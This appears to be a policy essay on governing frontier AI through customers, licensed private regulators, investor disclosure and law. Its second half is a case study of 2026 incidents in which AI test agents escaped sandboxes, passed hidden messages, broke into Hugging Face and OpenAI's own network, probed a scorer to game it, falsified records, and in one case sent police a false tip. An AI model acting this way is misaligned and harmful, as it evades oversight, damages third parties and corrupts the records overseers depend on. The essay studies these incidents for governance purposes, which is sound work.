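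States sometimes require customers to ask more of their suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to include inspection and audit rights in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical functions. A bank that runs such a function on an AI model must therefore ask for access that few customers would get, or perhaps want, on their own. As in American accreditation, the requirement applies to the supplier through a buyer.

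Customers show little sign of demanding commitments about catastrophic risk. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers worth over $100,000 each, according to Huxiu, and some of them must have bargaining power. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause. Its second-quarter revenue was nearly fifteen times what it had been a year earlier, so any business it lost over the change was too small to show in that figure. Many customers may never have heard of the change, though, and growth on that scale could hide the loss of those who objected.

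### Regulators that developers would hire

Customers might care more about safety if somebody competent certified it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops an idea the two first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that officials lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules are not democratically accountable.

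Under one proposal, a government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but in principle not on strictness, since all must meet the government's standard to keep their licences.

In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert panel licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that even the strongest known attacks can't get useful help with such weapons from a model. The panel decides what counts as high confidence and tightens its requirements as it learns. Organisations such as METR and Apollo could apply for licences, and would then have income that did not depend on donors or a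 developer's goodwill.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary form of private regulation. A developer that passed a private regulator's yearly audit would gain protection from most lawsuits over harm that customers do with its models. Ball argues that nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster uses the phone, and that without this protection, juries with no technical knowledge would write the first real standards for AI. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for instance if one escaped during testing.

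Injured people would lose from this bargain, because they could no longer sue a certified developer that had merely been careless. Ball mentions a milder form in which the full protection stops at some level of damage, such as $500 million. That would keep the threat of a lawsuit for the worst cases, where deterrence could prevent the most harm.

Neither design is much like anything now in force. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, come closest, but the auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, whereas Hadfield and Clark want the government to set the target.

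### Why paying for violations backfires

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to show why rewarding private regulators for each violation they catch fails to motivate them to do their job well.

The players are AI companies and the private regulators that oversee them. A regulator moves first. It can be careful and spend money on good tests, or it can be lax, which is free but catches nothing. The companies see its choice, then race to build a new system. A company can always take safety precautions, never take them, or take them only when its regulator is careful. The government pays the regulators but is not a player.

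In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time and precautions cost 1. A careless company works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gain. With a lax regulator, the companies' payoffs are:

- both careful: 100/2 − 1 = 49 each;
- both careless: 0.4 × 1.5 × 100/2 = 30 each;
- one careless, one careful: 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60 for the careless company and −1 for its rival.

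Both companies would do better if both were careful, but each gains by cheating. A careful regulator catches a careless company 60 per cent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a careful one. This brings the payoff from cheating on a careful rival below 49, so companies learn to take precautions only when the regulator is careful.

Whether regulators will be careful depends on how the government pays them. In a model by Bova and colleagues, being careful costs a regulator 1, and the government has 1.2 to offer. The government can offer a *bounty*, paid only for violations caught, or a *vigilant* incentive, which pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed a violation.

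| What the companies do | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take them only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Companies settle into the situation in the bottom row. Under the bounty, a careful regulator spends 1 on tests and deters the companies from cutting corners, so it finds no violations and earns nothing. A larger bounty would not help, because there would still be no violations to collect it on. The regulator gives up, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and ends with 0.2 after paying for the tests, while the lax one has to return the money.

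The top row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. If every company takes precautions regardless, a lax regulator collects 1.2 for doing nothing, and nobody notices. Regulators then drift into laxity, some company risks skipping precautions, and the problem returns. In the simulations, many regulators ended up careful, but not all.

The government's payment must also exceed 1/(1 − *q*²), where *q* is the chance that a lax regulator catches a careless company. If *q* is zero, any payment above 1 is enough, but if a lax regulator would catch half of careless companies, the payment must exceed 1.33.

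Bova and colleagues' scheme assumes that the government can find out for itself what a private regulator missed. They state this assumption and present private regulators as an addition to official monitoring. In their model, direct regulation by the state was better than their scheme at stopping dangerous carelessness, but it also held companies back where the gain from speed was worth the risk.

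If today's outside evaluators win contracts or grants through a reputation for catching companies out, that reputation can work as a bounty for finding problems. Donors who want good evaluations should therefore be willing to pay for competent work that finds nothing wrong.

### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

The model matches companies with regulators, so it can't show what happens when companies choose their own. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to a regulator they thought would judge them favourably. In the model, a careful regulator ends up only 0.2 better off than a lax one. A company that escapes scrutiny while its rival stays careful gains 11, the difference between 60 and 49. If the two sets of payoffs are in the same units, which the model does not require, the company could make laxity worthwhile for the regulator with a small fraction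 of its gain. It could do this without a bribe, by renewing its contract with whichever regulator gave it less trouble.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would audit each regulator's results and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short. Watching five or ten regulators is easier than watching a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report a competitor that won business by cheating.

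Ball adds a collective penalty. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient regulator, and B's badly supervised model causes major harm. If the government revokes the regulator's licence, both companies lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator that takes careless clients.

The reply is sound only if officials are willing to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and could not be held liable for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator had too little money to check the safety work it had delegated.

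Revoking a private regulator's licence would be even harder at the frontier of AI. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies can't sustain a competitive market in regulators. If most frontier developers shared one regulator, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and officials would hesitate, much as American accreditors did once their decisions could close a college. In Ball's example, the revocation also comes after the harm. Regulatory markets look more promising for the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring, lending or cars than for the handful that train the most capable models.

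### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Investors need no new institution, because securities law already requires companies to disclose information to them. The law has no provisions specific to AI safety, but a company that sells shares to the American public must describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A danger to people outside the company counts if it could also hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

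Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 90 pages to risk, including "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own and AI that improves itself.

Mowshowitz read the document closely and was less impressed. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, but treats most other ways of slowing down as steps the whole industry must take together. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. An investor deciding whether to buy the shares would want to know this, and no safety framework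 states it as bluntly.

The most specific disclosure came in an amendment on 10 November. Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR had published its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic five days earlier. That assessment, the approaching share sale and Anthropic's own policy could each explain the timing, and the dates aren't enough to tell which of them did.

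The law did give Anthropic a reason to speak. Companies can be sued for describing something as a possible risk when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+, and did not tell the public for months. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit over that statement to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. If Anthropic had concluded that it had met the threshold but still described this as a possibility, it would have risked a similar lawsuit.

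The choice between "expect" and "observed" also matters legally. To challenge a statement of belief, investors must show that the company did not hold the belief or that it misled them by leaving out facts. In October, METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic privately agreed.

### Penalties for a false statement

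| Where the statement appears | Who can act on it | What they must show | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Consumer protection agencies, in some cases | That it deceived consumers | Usually an order to stop, for a first offence |
| Safety framework or report under California's SB 53 | State attorney general | That it was materially false or misleading, and not a reasonable statement made in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |
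| Prospectus for a share sale | Buyers of the shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission and prosecutors | A material falsehood or omission; prosecutors must also prove that it was wilful | Buyers' losses, measured from the offering price; up to five years in prison |

Investors who buy shares and sue the company over its prospectus do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a reason to question a developer's safety claims before the public reads them, whereas no one has a comparable reason to check a voluntary pledge.

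The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's base offering was 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $73 because a safety statement was found to be false, buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion, nearly ten thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Anthropic could reduce the amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

But the penalty depends on the share price rather than the danger. While the shares trade above $83, people who bought them in the offering have almost nothing to claim, however serious the fact the company concealed. A safety failure that would kill strangers without costing shareholders much might not be material. A company can also satisfy the law by listing every danger it can think of in general terms, and Mowshowitz thought much of Anthropic's filing was repetitive boilerplate.

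Disclosure to investors should be a fairly durable norm. Anthropic must keep reporting for as long as it is listed, whatever its rivals do, and shareholders can sue even when the government has lost interest. Developers that stay private don't have to publish any such document. An Anthropic investor who reads the 90 pages and objects can sell the shares, but has little chance of changing the policy. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

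## The break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had no public shareholders, so it did not owe anyone the kind of disclosure that Anthropic later made in its prospectus, and California's safety law did not require it to report anything. Researchers, rival developers, state prosecutors and the European Commission had all responded by the end of the autumn, so the case is the best available comparison of how the three sources of norms work when something goes wrong.

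### What happened

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, working alone and without internet access. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

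Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

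Models from companies other than OpenAI also entered outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models had done so during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

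| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Found out |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut off the attackers | Found out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the break-in | Disclosed |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Followed up a security alert and traced the attack to its own agents | Found out |
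| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible | Disclosed |
| 30 July to September | Anthropic, Meta and Google | Disclosed or confirmed break-ins by their own models | Disclosed |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to keep its records and stop such tests | Demanded a change |
| 26 August | METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI | Published their findings; OpenAI said it had paused some training | Investigated; consequence OpenAI imposed on itself |
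| 30 September | California | Served OpenAI with a subpoena | Investigated |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Announced that it had suspended live internet access for internal evaluations | Consequence Anthropic imposed on itself |
| 14 October | European Commission | Had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews reported | Investigated |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | Sought a penalty |

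### Disclosure without a duty

Hugging Face stopped the attack about six days before OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on its own network. The two sides of the later lawsuit disagree about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

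In its own account, OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. They fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack within a day of tracing it. It had little to gain from silence, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the FBI. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described industry-wide pressure for a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report. In early August, its staff revealed more at Black Hat, a security conference. Security engineers commonly publish accounts of attacks so that other defenders can learn from them, and this professional custom seems to explain the detail of OpenAI's account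 better than any law does.

The developers also imposed the first consequences on themselves. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and on 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. It began requiring monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models used tools in training or tests. If one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said these measures had caused significant costs and delays, but outsiders cannot check how large they were.

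Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, though Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. In July one Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The suspension makes it harder to learn how a model behaves on the real internet, so Anthropic will have a reason to lift it, and it can do so without anyone else's agreement.

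There is little sign that customers forced any of these changes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, although his company was the injured party and might have been expected to press hardest. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders. This cooperation helped both companies establish the facts, but it would not deter a developer from taking the same risk.

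### What METR could investigate

METR was already asking developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. On 29 July, METR agreed terms with OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge.

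The investigators saw far more than an outside tester normally would. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, though a few refused.

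Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This corrected the first public explanation, given by OpenAI in July, that the agents were after the solutions. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Guarding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

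More worryingly, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records. The cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Outsiders can normally verify what a company did by reading its records, but this is less reliable if the AI under investigation can alter them.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, six of them close to ones METR had proposed. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's planned fixes or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR reported that all important redactions were mentioned, but readers did not learn some details of how OpenAI had trained the main model involved.

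The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators said they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Depending on a developer's invitation can affect an investigator's work. In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a safety investigator shouldn't have to weigh what to publish against the risk that developers will stop inviting outsiders.

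In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should compel access after sufficiently serious incidents. The reader's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Unlike METR, the board does not need permission from the companies it investigates, so it can criticise an airline without risking its access to the next crash. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, a protection METR lacked, which gives companies less reason to fear what the board writes.

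### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the law's definition depends on someone getting hurt. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but no one was injured at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests losses on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

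The closest fit in California's AI safety law was the provision on models that deceive their developers. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and their falsifications were small, which makes it hard to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

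Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft. His view has some merit, because SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting on its own had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Lawyers could still have disputed whether the break-in met that test, but there would at least have been a case for requiring a report. New York and Illinois largely copied SB 53, so their laws probably have the same gap.

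### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

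The July tests had lacked monitoring, so the straightforward reading is that OpenAI had learned from a failure and wanted its competitors to avoid repeating it. The less generous reading is that the rules would hold back rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Fortune that monitoring technology and extra staff would create a "moat" around established companies, especially against newer ones. He added in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the safeguards might still be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems, so it could gain from a rule that made developers buy them.

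SB 53's main duties fall only on developers above its revenue threshold, which weakens the moat argument. Start-ups would be affected only if legislators later lowered that threshold or other customers and states adopted the same standard. For now, the costs would fall on Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that can afford them.

OpenAI also stood to gain in a subtler way, because it was already introducing much of what it proposed. A law would have cost it little more than its own new policy and would have stopped large rivals from saving money by doing less. That would help OpenAI commercially, but it would also solve a real safety problem, since a developer that monitors alone bears a cost its competitors avoid. Either motive could have led OpenAI to propose the same rule, and no public evidence shows which one mattered more.

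The proposal's wording is a better reason for caution. It concerns harm to third parties, so it could leave out an agent that took over only its developer's own network. It also might not cover the messages that agents exchanged in May, which were the most important warning. OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended, too late for much to happen that year, and there is no sign that the state had amended SB 53 by early December.

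### California's lawsuit

State officials could also use consumer protection and privacy laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken such laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in. The letter imposed no penalty, but it put OpenAI on notice that destroying evidence could lead to one. All 15 signatories were Republicans, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so the states' interest was not limited to one party.

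Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which lets officials act against a danger to the community. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while running dangerous tests without them. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

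OpenAI has a point about fairness, given what Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed. But other companies' failures would not excuse a misleading promise if OpenAI made one. The scale of the attack on Hugging Face also gives the state a reason to start with it.

The financial penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million after courts counted its misleading communications about surgical mesh individually.

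A court order could matter more than the money. California wants a judge to make OpenAI end the alleged practices and remove the danger, which could make some of the company's voluntary safeguards legally required. But an order would bind only OpenAI, and the case might settle before a judge rules.

### The European inquiries

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, revealed in October that the Commission's AI Office had questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. The office had first looked at what the two companies had published or volunteered and found it insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews.

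The AI Act may not apply to the tests, because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the act applied.

The Commission has two reasonable replies. First, some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and they copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Second, the act requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Including that word would be odd if the act covered nothing a developer did before release. But an exemption that ended whenever a test went wrong would give researchers little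 protection, so the outcome is uncertain.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin that month or slip into January.

### Speed, evidence and lasting duties

Companies responded fastest. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after ending it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. METR's researchers agreed terms eight days after that and published their findings within a month. California filed its suit almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Officials can act much faster, as they did in June with the order against Claude Mythos 5, but California's officials were gathering evidence to use in court.

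The professional response produced the most detailed facts. Outsiders could compare some of them with a second source, because Hugging Face had its own logs and published a long report based on them. For example, both investigations gave the same date for when the agents lost access. Outsiders would have no separate record if agents misbehaved entirely inside a developer's network, because there would be no outside victim holding evidence.

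METR's terms excluded the question of whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern, but a state investigation produced evidence on it. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, and Xinhua reports the state's claim that only 27 of those cases were public. The two totals may not use the same definition of an incident, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give it details of all of them. Even so, the number of cases suggests that the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern.

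None of the three sources of norms had created a lasting general duty by early December. OpenAI can change its monitoring rules, and Anthropic can restore internet access. The evaluator agreements of October and November gave outsiders a better view of both companies, but the companies signed them voluntarily. Only California and the Commission have the power to impose lasting duties without the developers' consent, and they could still do so.

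### Do durable rules follow failures?

People often say that lasting safety rules come after disasters. American drug law fits this pattern, because Congress acted less than a year after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed a hundred people. By that standard, the five months since the Hugging Face attack are too short to prove the idea wrong. The attack also did far less harm, exposing five datasets, so it puts less pressure on legislators.

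The record so far suggests that the laws came first, though. SB 53 and the AI Act were both in place before the break-ins, and neither was a response to a disaster caused by a frontier model. California's suit relies on even older laws. The break-ins gave officials a reason to use powers they already had and exposed a gap in the only state frontier AI law then in force.

The drug law also took years to pass. Reformers had been seeking a new law since 1933, and the deaths helped them get a bill through Congress. If the same thing happens with AI, much of the drafting is already done. Wiener's earlier definition of an incident, OpenAI's proposed amendment and METR's plan for independent investigations could all go into a bill in 2027, when legislators will know more about whether the developers' voluntary changes have lasted.
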